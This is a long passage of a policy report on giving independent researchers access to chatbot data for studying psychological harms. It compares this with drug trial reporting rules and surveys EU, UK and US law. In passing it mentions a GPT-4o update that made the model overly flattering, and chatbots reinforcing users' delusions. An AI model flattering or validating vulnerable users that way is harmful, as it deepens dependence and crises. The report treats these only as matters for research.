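Sponsors who ignore the law have faced little risk of a penalty. By April 2026, the FDA had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, Wicks and Clissold report. That is about one formal notice for every 375 trials the agency wrote about in March. The FDA can fine sponsors that don't correct the problem within 30 days of a formal notice, but its *ClinicalTrials.gov* page shows no fines for any of the eight notices. When campaigners petitioned for fines, the agency agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused to commit to penalties, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. Two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received letters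 in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

Europe has done no better. A law that took effect in 2022 gives sponsors 12 months to post results. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* covers the first 234 trials to reach their deadline, of which 116 reported on time, 20 reported late and 98 published no substantive results. The team also found 47 supposed results documents that omitted a primary outcome, the number of participants or both, and apparently nobody had checked the files. Campaigners wrote to the European Medicines Agency about the gaps, and EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network to letter* (2026) promises better reminders, monitoring and guidance. National governments are responsible for supervising trials and, according to the response, are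 considering further measures.

Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that in France, registries had results within three years for 69% of private-sector trials completed in 2021, but only 21% of public-sector ones. If a reporting rule for chatbot research applied only to developers, the results of many university studies could still go unreported.

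Every trial behind a newly approved drug complied, while many others didn't, probably because companies seeking approval tend to have staff who handle such paperwork and because they need the regulator's approval. Of the 41 trials in the neuropsychiatric study, 32 posted their results within 30 days of the drug's approval. This suggests that a reporting duty works best when it is tied to a decision the company cares about, and chatbot developers seldom face such decisions.

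### JAMA asks for a second statistician

Posting a summary doesn't help if the sponsor's analysis is wrong. In July 2005 JAMA began requiring an academic statistician to independently analyse the data from industry-sponsored trials. Some people in the field expected drug companies to boycott the journal.

Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues (2010), in *JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies after Introducing a Requirement*, counted the trials with any industry support in the three years before and after the change. They used two rival journals, which had no such rule, for comparison:

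| Journal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| JAMA | 107 of 178 trials (60%) | 63 of 133 (47%) |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 155 of 258 (60%) | 196 of 276 (71%) |
| *The Lancet* | 106 of 199 (53%) | 129 of 210 (61%) |

(The paper gives different percentages because it divides each journal's industry trials between the two periods.)

Companies may well have sent their trials to the other two journals, as Wager and colleagues suggest, but a boycott explains only part of the pattern. In JAMA, trials funded entirely by industry fell from 49 to 39, and their share of all the journal's trials hardly changed. Jointly funded trials fell most steeply, from 23 to 5, followed by trials that had received only free drugs or equipment, from 35 to 19. Academics generally analysed these last two kinds already, so the rule should have made little difference to those trials.

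JAMA dropped the requirement in 2013 because it had found no significant changes in study results, according to *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials*, a systematic review. That is a fair reason to drop an expensive check, but the check may still have been useful. Sponsors who expected an outsider to repeat their analysis may have taken more care with it from the start, and those with the weakest analyses may have submitted to other journals. JAMA kept a milder rule that at least one author independent of the funder must take responsibility for the data and analysis.

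Chatbot research could benefit from even the milder version of JAMA's rule. A second statistician with the records from the OpenAI–MIT trial could quickly have settled whether its first analysis treated repeated measurements of one person as different people. OpenAI's researchers analyzed three million conversations alone, so no outside author could have given the assurance JAMA requires. JAMA's experience suggests that several journals would need to adopt the same rule together, as they did with registration. Even then, developers could avoid the rule by publishing on their own websites.

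### Study 329

A reanalysis sometimes reverses a trial's conclusions. In 2001, researchers reported that the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, was safe and effective for people aged 12 to 18. SmithKline Beecham, now GSK, sponsored their trial, Study 329, which assigned 275 participants to paroxetine, a placebo or an older antidepressant. New York's attorney general sued the company in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported its data on young people.

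A new team reanalysed the trial in 2015 and concluded that it had not shown paroxetine to be safe or effective. Depression scores had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team also found a clinically significant increase in suicidal thoughts and behaviour on paroxetine.

To count the harms, the team needed records that no journal article contains. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains that, for 34% of participants, the researchers had the original case report forms, on which doctors recorded what happened to each patient. They found that the first analysis had put some events in the wrong category, so an event that belonged under "suicidality" might appear as "mood lability". Anyone who worked only from a table of coded events would have missed this. The same could happen if a developer gave researchers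 an automated classifier's labels without the conversations, because a label such as "emotional distress" could cover both a bad day at work and a suicide plan.

Until 2025, the journal that published Study 329 had not attached an expression of concern, which is a formal warning that an article may be unreliable. It did so after a critic sued its publisher (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). A judge later dismissed the lawsuit (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*). GSK had already agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including that it had unlawfully promoted Paxil for adolescents.

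### Who decides who sees the records?

Companies can't just post patients' records online, and few critics would trust a company that chose who reanalyzed its data. The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project, which Yale University researchers have run since 2011, acts as an intermediary. Its main partners have been the drug and device makers Johnson & Johnson and Medtronic. By 2018 it offered data from more than 250 trials, according to *The Open Translational Science in Schizophrenia (OPTICS) project*, which used YODA to obtain data from schizophrenia trials by Janssen, Johnson & Johnson's drug business.

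Applicants send YODA a formal request with a defined analysis plan, and YODA's reviewers decide whether to approve it. The data statement in *Amivantamab plus lazertinib in osimertinib-relapsed EGFR-mutant advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, a cancer trial that shares its data this way, gives a median response time to inquiries of 15 days. The statement also rules out using the data in litigation or for commercial interests.

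This is a good model for chatbot records, because a company that joins such a scheme can't turn away a researcher for being a critic. But companies choose whether to join. In the cancer trial, data become available only after publication, so a company with the same terms could keep a study out of reach by never publishing it. The ban on litigation reassures companies, but lawsuits have produced some of the most important evidence about technology companies, including Meta's unpublished study of people who left Facebook. Employees of both partner companies also co-wrote the project's account of itself, *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018).

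The number of trials with data available is also a poor measure of how much those data are used. Shared data can help correct errors only if someone has the time and money to analyse them, so a chatbot scheme would need to pay for reanalysis as well as storage.

### How chatbots differ from drugs

The FDA's strongest power over drug companies is that they can't sell a new drug without its approval. A developer can usually release a chatbot to millions of people without anyone's approval. The 2007 law also doesn't cover most research on chatbots. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the law's requirements exclude observational and behavioural studies. A trial of whether a chatbot's memory makes lonely people dependent would probably be excluded. A chatbot sold by its maker as a treatment for depression may count as a medical device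 and come under the law. A companion app that makes no medical claims generally won't, although its users may be just as vulnerable.

A developer may also replace a chatbot's model halfway through a study, whereas a paroxetine tablet contains the same molecule throughout a trial. A registry entry that named only "ChatGPT" would be about as informative as one that named only "an antidepressant". The research team should list the model version, the memory settings and as much of the system prompt as it knows, and specify in advance how the analysis will handle an update. The team could then add a dated note to the entry whenever the product changed.

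Medicine's reporting deadlines would be too slow for chatbot studies. The reanalysis of Study 329 came out 14 years after the original paper, but it was useful to doctors because they could still prescribe paroxetine. Few people will be using today's chatbot models in 14 years, and a developer might withdraw one before a 12-month reporting deadline.

Drug trials are expensive and separate, so they are fairly easy to list. Software companies test product changes constantly, and no public registry records those tests. A developer that ran 500 experiments a year and measured 20 outcomes in each would get about 500 "significant" results at the 5% threshold even if none of the changes had any effect.

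It would be better to base a registration rule on what the company changes than on what it measures, and to cover changes to memory, emotional tone and notifications that draw people back. A rule that covered only experiments measuring loneliness or dependence would give companies a reason not to measure either. Registering every change to the colour of a button would be pointless.

Privacy is the last big difference. A trial record mostly consists of dates, doses and scores, and a data manager can remove names or group ages into bands. People's conversations identify them in much less predictable ways. If someone mentions a town, a job and an illness that each apply to one person in 1,000, and the three are unrelated, the combination applies to about one person in a billion. Researchers would therefore usually have to study chat logs inside a secure research environment, which makes reanalysis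 slower and more expensive than if they could be sent a file.

### What would need a law

Journals, universities and funders could impose several of these reforms on chatbot research now:

| Reform | Possible now | Needs a law |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A condition of publication, ethics approval or funding | Companies' own studies and product experiments |
| Reporting results | A condition of university employment or a grant | Results that a company prefers to keep private |
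| Independent analysis | A condition of publication in a journal | Figures that companies publish themselves |
| Access to records | A term of the data access agreement | Records from a company that refuses |

Universities have the most direct control, because an ethics committee can withhold approval until a team has registered its study. *Clinical trial registration and reporting* recommends that universities also pay for staff to help researchers comply, and that they impose consequences on those who don't. A written policy alone probably won't be enough, given the low French figures for public-sector trials.

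Funders can set their own reporting rules without waiting for a change in the law. In 2016, the US National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's medical research, adopted a policy on reporting trial results, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. Funders of chatbot research could hold back the last part of each grant until the team posts its results. OpenAI could do the same in its programme on teenagers.

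All of this leaves out research that a company pays for, carries out and keeps to itself. Voluntary partnerships can open some of it, but only a law can compel an unwilling developer to take part. *Legislation for trial registration and data transparency* argues that only legislation can ensure that every trial is registered and reported, but the American and European figures show that laws don't ensure this when nobody enforces them. A law on chatbot research would need a regulator that checks what companies submit and is willing to fine those that don't comply.

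## Which laws already let researchers demand data, and do they cover chatbots?

The European Union has the strongest law of this kind. Its Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, gives outside researchers a right to data from the largest services, including data the public can't see. ChatGPT must comply by January 2027, although it is unclear whether the researchers' right will cover ordinary conversations or only web searches. Britain has created a similar power but has not yet used it. Under existing rules in the United States, information about chatbots mostly goes to government agencies instead of researchers.

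### Public and non-public data

The DSA's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must first designate a service as a "very large online platform" or a "very large online search engine". It had designated 28 services by the time it designated ChatGPT, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*.

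Each of these companies has to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" that its service creates in the EU. The list of risks covers illegal content, harm to elections and "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being", as Peers (2026), a law professor, explains in *Digital Services Act*. Article 40 of the Act lets researchers request data to study the same risks, through two separate procedures:

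| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Anything people can already see on the service | Internal records, such as user reports or product tests |
| Who can apply | Independent researchers, including those at non-profits | Vetted researchers at a research organisation |
| Who decides | The company | A national regulator |
| In effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |

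Researchers need a legal right to access even public data because companies can block the automated tools that collect it in bulk. The second procedure matters more for research on psychosocial outcomes because chat logs are private.

The Commission has rejected the narrow view of systemic risk that companies have argued for. In a decision against X, it said that research may examine both a service's design and how people use it, and may draw on many fields, including psychology. According to Marsh and Seiling (2026), *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, it also accepted small and exploratory studies. The decision concerned public data, but vetted researchers have to study the same list of risks. A project on whether a chatbot makes teenagers dependent would easily fit, but a project on which tone of voice people most enjoy probably wouldn't, unless the team could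 connect it to a serious harm.

### How a vetted request works

In July 2025 the Commission adopted a delegated act, which supplements the main law with detailed rules for requesting non-public data. Applications opened that October.

Researchers can apply to the regulator in their own country or in the country where the company has its EU base. Their own country's regulator only gives an opinion, and the regulator where the company is based decides. For most of the big American platforms and for TikTok, the deciding regulator is Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator. It expects so many applications that it encourages researchers in the EU to apply to their own country's regulator first, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. Researchers outside the EU can also apply if they study risks within it.

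The Act sets seven conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the project, keep the data secure, request no more data than they need, study a systemic risk or a company's response to one, and commit to publishing the results free of charge. An FAQ by the European Commission (2025) lists most of these. The Act doesn't specify whether a company grant from several years ago would disqualify an applicant, which matters in a field where many researchers have had industry ties.

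The regulator has 80 working days to decide. If it approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request", and the company must provide the data. The *Broadcasting Act 2009*, as updated by the Law Reform Commission, repeats this duty in Irish law. The regulator can also end the access if the researchers stop meeting the conditions, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

Under the Act, a company has 15 days to ask for changes to a request. It can argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger confidential information, especially trade secrets, or the security of its service. It must suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator then has 15 days to rule.

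In the 2020 election studies, Meta treated minutes of use as business information and declined to release them. Under Article 40, it could still have claimed confidentiality, but it would have had to offer an alternative, such as letting researchers analyse the minutes in a secure research environment, and someone else would have decided whether that was good enough. A company also can't object on the ground that it expects an unfavourable result.

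The right covers only data that already exist. Researchers could request the results of a past experiment in which a developer gave some users a warmer chatbot, but they couldn't make the developer run a new experiment or measure loneliness. If the company never asked its users how they felt, its records will contain what people typed and how long they stayed, and researchers will need consenting volunteers to learn more.

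### Ten months without an approval

By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features.

In mid-September they had still not approved any of them, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, which *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises. But two weeks earlier, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reported that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, was already using vetted access to study Google's AI-written search summaries. AlgorithmWatch may have applied without yet receiving any data, which would explain the difference.

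*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) is a refused team's account of its application. The team, a legal scholar and two computer scientists at Dutch universities, applied on the day the system opened. They wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including reports from users and the company's internal moderation guidelines. The Irish regulator refused on February 19, 2026, because the application had failed five of the seven conditions.

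Some of these failures were technical. All three researchers had university posts, but the regulator didn't accept their proof because the documents weren't in English or Irish, the only languages Ireland accepts. More seriously, the regulator objected that the team hadn't sufficiently justified which data and periods it needed, shown that it could keep the data secure, or explained what it could publish without exposing people.

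Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and note that they applied before the regulators issued most of their guidance. Still, two members of the team had taken part in a pilot scheme for this procedure, and the team used the same security standards that had won it research grants. If they failed most of the conditions, a psychologist applying for the first time would probably need a university lawyer, a data protection officer and a security specialist.

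Strict checks are reasonable for data as personal as chat logs. Delaying access over a missing translation is harder to justify, and delays are especially harmful in chatbot research because the model may have changed before researchers see the records.

Applicants also have to describe data they've never seen. The rules require companies to publish catalogues of what they hold, but Bruns reports that Weller called the existing ones underdeveloped and highly superficial. Researchers in the election project had the same problem when Meta's staff answered precise questions but volunteered nothing. A detailed catalogue would be an easy way to help a team ask for the right records the first time.

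Even if an application is approved, the findings won't be easy to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect that contracts will confine the data to the research team, so peer reviewers couldn't inspect the data and a second team would have to apply for it themselves. A researcher comparing three chatbots would also have to apply separately for each one.

### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

The Commission has so far enforced only the older right to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA, including €40 million for obstructing researchers.

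According to Marsh and Seiling's account of the decision, X had no process for judging applications for five months after the right took effect, and it approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X told the Commission that three employees worked part-time on the requests. Applicants sometimes waited more than a month, while X demanded answers from researchers within two weeks. It also steered rejected applicants towards a paid service that cost at least $5,000 a month.

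Under the decision, a company can't charge researchers for public data in this way, or reject them because they have no university post or live outside the EU. It also can't use its terms of service to stop eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically.

Davidson and colleagues found that developers' terms leave the legality of some research uncertain, including studies that test a chatbot's guardrails. Article 40 might now protect an eligible team that sends thousands of scripted messages to ChatGPT's search function and records the answers. But nobody has tested whether an answer written for one person counts as publicly accessible, and OpenAI could argue that it doesn't.

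In October 2025 the European Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). TikTok replied that looser data safeguards could conflict with European privacy law and asked regulators to explain how to comply with both that law and the Act (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). That request is fair, but privacy law is a weak reason to withhold public posts from researchers who meet the Act's security conditions.

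Approval rates alone don't show which companies are cooperating, because a company can approve most applications and still provide poor data. According to conference notes on Snurblog, Bruns's website, X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. But the Commission provisionally found TikTok in breach too, and Goanta and Iamnitchi describe the tool that TikTok offers researchers as incomplete and buggy.

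Meta's case remains open. On November 30, 2026, the company settled a related dispute by promising to let people report illegal content in two clicks, but the findings on researchers' access were still unresolved more than a year after the Commission announced them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*). The Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's annual worldwide revenue, which is a serious threat, but a company can evidently still delay for a long time.

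### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

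"Search engine" sounds like an odd label for a chatbot, but calling ChatGPT a platform could have helped OpenAI avoid liability for its replies. European law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and OpenAI could have argued that the chatbot's replies were also other people's content, as The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* explains. The Digital Services Act defines platforms as hosting services but leaves the legal category of search engines open, according to *Between Search and Platform* (2026), so the Commission's label doesn't concede that ChatGPT's replies qualify for this protection.

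The designation leaves it unclear how far the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers what ChatGPT does besides searching. Politico reported that most conversations are not covered, according to The Next Web. On that reading, the Act would apply when someone asks ChatGPT for a list of election candidates, but perhaps not when they go on to discuss whom to vote for. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, said its strongest rules do not cover the chatbot's own risks, including emotional dependency and addictive design.

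Vermeulen and Lemoine are more hopeful. They argue that the chat function may be one of the "related systems" whose risks companies must assess along with those of the service itself. The decision also names ChatGPT as a whole, although Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* describes it as an open question whether the Commission will apply the Act to the whole service.

The narrow view has a precedent in Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messaging, as Vermeulen and Lemoine acknowledge. But messages between friends are easier to separate from a public feed than chatting is from searching. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about the side effects of an antidepressant, and it searches the web. The person then writes that they have stopped taking the drug, haven't slept for three days and believe the chatbot is sending them signs. A researcher who received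 only the search part would see the question about side effects but not the later messages that show a crisis.

The full text of the decision wasn't public when these commentators wrote, so they were partly guessing. The first real test will probably come when a vetted researcher asks for conversations and OpenAI objects.

### What a team could request from OpenAI

Under the narrow reading, researchers could still study which sources ChatGPT chooses when people search for help with self-harm, how often such searches lead to a crisis service, and whether teenagers and adults get different answers. They could also request the results of OpenAI's past experiments on the search function. These projects concern well-being, but they would reveal little about loneliness or dependence, which develop through long conversations.

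If the broad reading prevails, a team could investigate the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too flattering. It would ask for the dates when different accounts received the update, the weekly rate at which OpenAI's automated classifiers flagged signs of delusion, and a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations to read in a secure research environment. OpenAI could object if it no longer had some of these records, so a careful application would list acceptable substitutes.

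Sample size would no longer be a problem. A random sample of one in 1,000 of the EU's search users would include 159,100 people. If OpenAI's worldwide estimate of 0.07% applied to them, about 111 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

If a team applied in early January 2027 and the Irish regulator kept to its 80 working days, a decision would come around the end of April. An objection from OpenAI could add another month, and the experience of the first 49 applicants suggests the whole process may take much longer.

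Designated companies must also publish their risk assessments and the reports of outside auditors every year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes them as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. The first group of companies assessed their risks in August 2023 but did not publish the results until November 2024. On the same schedule, ChatGPT's first assessment would appear around April 2028. It could show which psychological risks OpenAI considers serious and what the company has done about them, but it needn't contain data that anyone could reanalyse.

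### Chatbots that Article 40 misses

ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to receive its own designation under the Act. The Commission has said that it can also apply the rules to AI models built into a designated service, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. It was already investigating Grok, X's chatbot, before it designated ChatGPT, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Researchers could similarly argue that the Act covers an assistant built into Google's search engine or Instagram.

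Companion apps are the biggest omission. An app with ten million European users who talked to it for three hours a day would fall far below the threshold of 45 million monthly users, which counts people who open an app only once a month. Counting users makes sense for risks such as election interference, where reach matters most, but it is a poor guide to emotional dependence, because a small service can do a lot of harm to each user.

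The AI Act, the EU's other main law on the subject, doesn't give researchers a right to demand data. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks, and the Commission began enforcing those duties in August 2026, but the information goes to regulators. The official guidance also concentrates on weapons, hacking, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over models, according to The Next Web.

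### Britain's unused power

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government make regulations requiring online services to give researchers information about online safety. Until ministers make those regulations, companies have no new duty to share anything.

More than a year after the Act passed, the UK still had no working system. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, writes that decisions were still needed on the governance, funding and technical design of an independent intermediary between researchers and companies. Boutopoulou is the lead author of a report, for a publicly funded taskforce, that recommends building this body in stages.

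The power is also limited to services that the Online Safety Act regulates. Ofcom, the regulator, said in 2024 that these include chatbots that search the web and services where people share chatbots they have made. Character.AI's user-made characters and ChatGPT's search function would fit that description. A companion chatbot that offered neither feature and only talked to one person at a time would not be covered. Britain could therefore have the same problem as the EU, where researchers can get data on searches but not on the conversations that matter most for loneliness.

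The taskforce also sees promise in Britain's new "Smart Data" framework, which could eventually let people send their records from a company straight to a research project. This would make donating chatbot conversations much easier than it is now. A volunteer could agree once and then share conversations for a year, and researchers wouldn't need to write a browser extension, but the data would still come only from people who volunteer.

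### American agencies receive most of the information

No federal law in the United States gives researchers a right to chatbot data. Boutopoulou reports that senators of both parties have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would create such a right for social media data. Under the 2023 version, the National Science Foundation would have reviewed proposed projects, and large platforms would have had to provide the data for those it approved.

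That version defined a platform as a service that mainly lets people interact with content from other users. ChatGPT and Replika don't fit this definition, and Character.AI might not either, since its users mostly talk to the characters instead of to one another. If the new bill keeps this definition, it could pass and still leave researchers with no right to chat logs.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to answer detailed questions, for its own use, about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they measure and monitor harm to children and teenagers, how they make money from engagement, and how they design and approve characters. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

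If the companies had run good internal studies of dependence, the FTC could now have some of the best evidence on it. But the FTC has to protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and it has no deadline for publishing a report. Its study of AI partnerships began in January 2024 and produced a staff report a year later, while its study of how social media and video services use personal data ran from December 2020 to September 2024. At the slower pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029. Academics can't demand the companies' answers in the meantime. The FTC also didn't send orders to Anthropic or Replika.

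California's Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, specifically regulates companion chatbots. It requires operators to have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The law's definition of a companion chatbot covers any chatbot that can meet a person's social needs across many conversations, so it may apply to general-purpose products as well as companion apps.

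From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their procedures and stating how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year. The office will publish the data on its website.

The referral count will be hard to interpret. The imagined classifier from earlier checked a million users for suicidal planning, caught 1,350 real cases and raised 9,985 false alarms. If each flag produced one referral, the company would report 11,335. If engineers then improved the classifier so that it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 unaffected users instead of one in 100, false alarms would fall to about 1,000 and the total to about 2,350. Referrals would drop by 79%, even though the number of users in crisis and the number of them the company caught had stayed the same.

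A rise in referrals is hard to interpret, because it could mean more users, more distress or a more sensitive classifier. To make the figures useful, companies would at least have to report how many people used the chatbot and how well their classifiers worked. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies report how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, but legislators removed that requirement. The public would have learned more about the chatbot's behaviour from that figure than from a count of referrals.

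New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and refer people to help, but it doesn't require similar reports. Legislators in other states, including Washington and Oregon, introduced companion chatbot bills in 2026. Comparing reports from several states could reveal whether a company tells regulators different things, but referral counts from any number of states can't show whether heavy use makes people lonelier or whether a referral led anyone to get help.

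The newest American measure is voluntary. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards exist. The deadlines alone don't commit anyone to examining psychological effects. An auditor with access to usage data could check a developer's claims about dependence or suicidal thinking, but only if the audit's terms cover those claims.

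## What would a good data access mandate for chatbots contain?

Even in Europe, researchers have no clear legal right to access ordinary chatbot conversations. Several groups have proposed ways to provide access, but most of these depend on companies agreeing to take part, and each would supply only some of what researchers need.

### From donation buttons to shared repositories

*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, offered some early ideas. Users could donate their chat logs, ideally through a "share your data with researchers" option in the chatbot. Companies could publish statistics on how people use chatbots in sensitive areas such as health care, as OpenAI and Anthropic have since done, though outsiders can't recalculate their figures. Companies could also give researchers direct access to logs and to details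 such as timestamps, the system version and refusals. Nicholas recommended pilot programmes for this last option and warned that privacy technology might not reduce the risks enough to justify it.

Moore and colleagues, the Stanford-led team that studied 19 delusional users, want companies to put anonymised records of harmful conversations into secure repositories for independent researchers and public health authorities. The repositories would include borderline cases, where someone's use looked worrying but led to no reported harm. Companies would also publish their safety experiments, whatever the results.

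This would give researchers far more cases than they can find now. The largest collection outside the companies, the Human Line Project's, had almost 450 stories in June 2026, according to Mills Rodrigo. But a repository of bad and nearly bad cases contains no ordinary conversations. Researchers could describe how a crisis develops, but they couldn't say how common crises are, or whether chatbots flatter people just as much in conversations that end well. Adding a random sample of unflagged conversations would let them answer both questions.

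Four members of the same team also wrote Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a one-page brief for policymakers. It recommends reporting requirements, independent evaluators and access to models for outside auditors. Model access, like audits with scripted messages, wouldn't show how many users are in crisis.

The Center for Humane Technology would like companies to build a shared query system, so that researchers could run the same query on several companies' records. Researchers could then compare chatbots, which they can't do with one company's logs. The Center also proposes a large independent store of donated conversations in case the companies refuse.

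The Center helped found the AI Psychological Research Coalition, which held its first conference on October 19 and 20, 2026. Participants agreed on seven areas for urgent research, including dependence, acute mental illness and child development, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), a blog post that summarises the coalition's announcement. They also planned shared research infrastructure, a continually updated literature review and help with coordinating funding. Shared infrastructure would help teams compare and check each other's work, but it can hold only the records that companies or users provide.

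Matias and Epps focus more on funding. They credit the sociologist Alondra Nelson with the idea of setting aside 3–5% of AI companies' research budgets for independent science. They also suggest that hospitals ask new patients about their chatbot use and invite them to join long-term studies. This would give researchers the medical outcomes that chat logs lack, but it wouldn't give them access to the logs.

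JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, supports making some of this compulsory. It found that social media companies' voluntary commitments had done little to prevent harm, and recommended a law that requires transparency and supports independent oversight. By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, most of them aimed at protecting users directly. These laws are a further reason to open the records, because without company data, outsiders can't easily tell whether a compulsory break reminder leads anyone to take a break. Eric Lin, a psychiatrist who testified for Washington State's law, told Mills Rodrigo that he wished the big companies would share more data so that people could make better-informed decisions.

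### What companies would have to keep and share

The law should cover any chatbot that can hold an emotional conversation, even if its maker advertises it for something else. JCOTS found no meaningful policy distinction between companion apps and general-purpose chatbots that people use for companionship.

Researchers would need four kinds of records: chat logs, a dated history of changes to the product, the results of product experiments, and safety flags with the scores behind them. These differ a great deal in how much they reveal about individuals, so the law could set three levels of access:

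| Level | Records | Who could use them |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Number of users, weekly rates of flagged users, dates of model updates | Anyone |
| Restricted | Individual accounts without the text: model version, time spent, flags, experimental group | Vetted researchers |
| Most sensitive | The text of sampled conversations | Vetted researchers with ethics approval, inside a secure research environment |

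Nicholas left information about users out of his proposal because it could identify them. But researchers need to know which conversations came from the same person to study dependence. A company could replace each account name with a random code that differs for every project, so that two teams couldn't combine their data to learn more about someone.

The law would also have to require companies to keep these records, since otherwise they could delete the data before any researcher applied for access. After each major update, a company could preserve a random sample of accounts for two years. If a user deleted a conversation, the company would delete the text but record the deletion, so that researchers could see how much was missing.

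### Approval, analysis and payment

A regulator should enforce the law, but it doesn't have to judge every project individually. European regulators have been slow to approve applications under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, partly because each team has to describe and justify its own dataset. An independent panel could approve some standard datasets in advance, such as weekly counts of flags by model version. Teams requesting one would then only have to show that they were qualified and could keep the data safe. Requests for conversation text would still get a full review. The company could raise security or privacy problems, but the panel would decide, as an independent panel does in Yale's scheme for drug trial data. Applicants should disclose money from campaign groups and law firms as well as from AI companies.

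The researchers should run the analysis themselves. Company engineers would still have to extract the data, and at this stage Facebook once left out half of its US users without noticing. To check for omissions, an outside auditor could open 50 test accounts before a study, hold scripted conversations and later look for them in the extract. If the company had left out a random 10% of accounts, there would be a 99.5% chance that at least one test account was missing (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). Real omissions are seldom random, so the test accounts would need to vary in age, country and pattern of use. People who had donated their logs could also let the auditor compare their copies with the company's.

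Journal reviewers and a second research team should be able to enter the same environment. Davidson and colleagues point out that some social media platforms no longer let researchers share data, even for peer review. A chatbot law should prohibit such restrictions.

A public fund would stop companies from choosing which researchers to support. A levy of one cent a year per weekly user would raise $12 million from ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users, more than twice the size of OpenAI's grant programme on teenagers. The proposal for 3–5% of research budgets could raise much more. For a company that spent $10 billion on research, 3% would be $300 million, enough for about 460 grants of the US National Institute of Mental Health's median size. But companies could define "research budget" narrowly, and users are easier to count. The fund should also cover the cost of handling sensitive data. OpenAI's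 programme on teenagers caps indirect costs, such as buildings and administration, at 10%, according to SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026).

As in a good contract, the company would have 30 days to comment on the results but no veto. Staff at the secure environment would already have checked the results for personal details, so the company would mainly look for factual and security errors.

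### What privacy costs in accuracy

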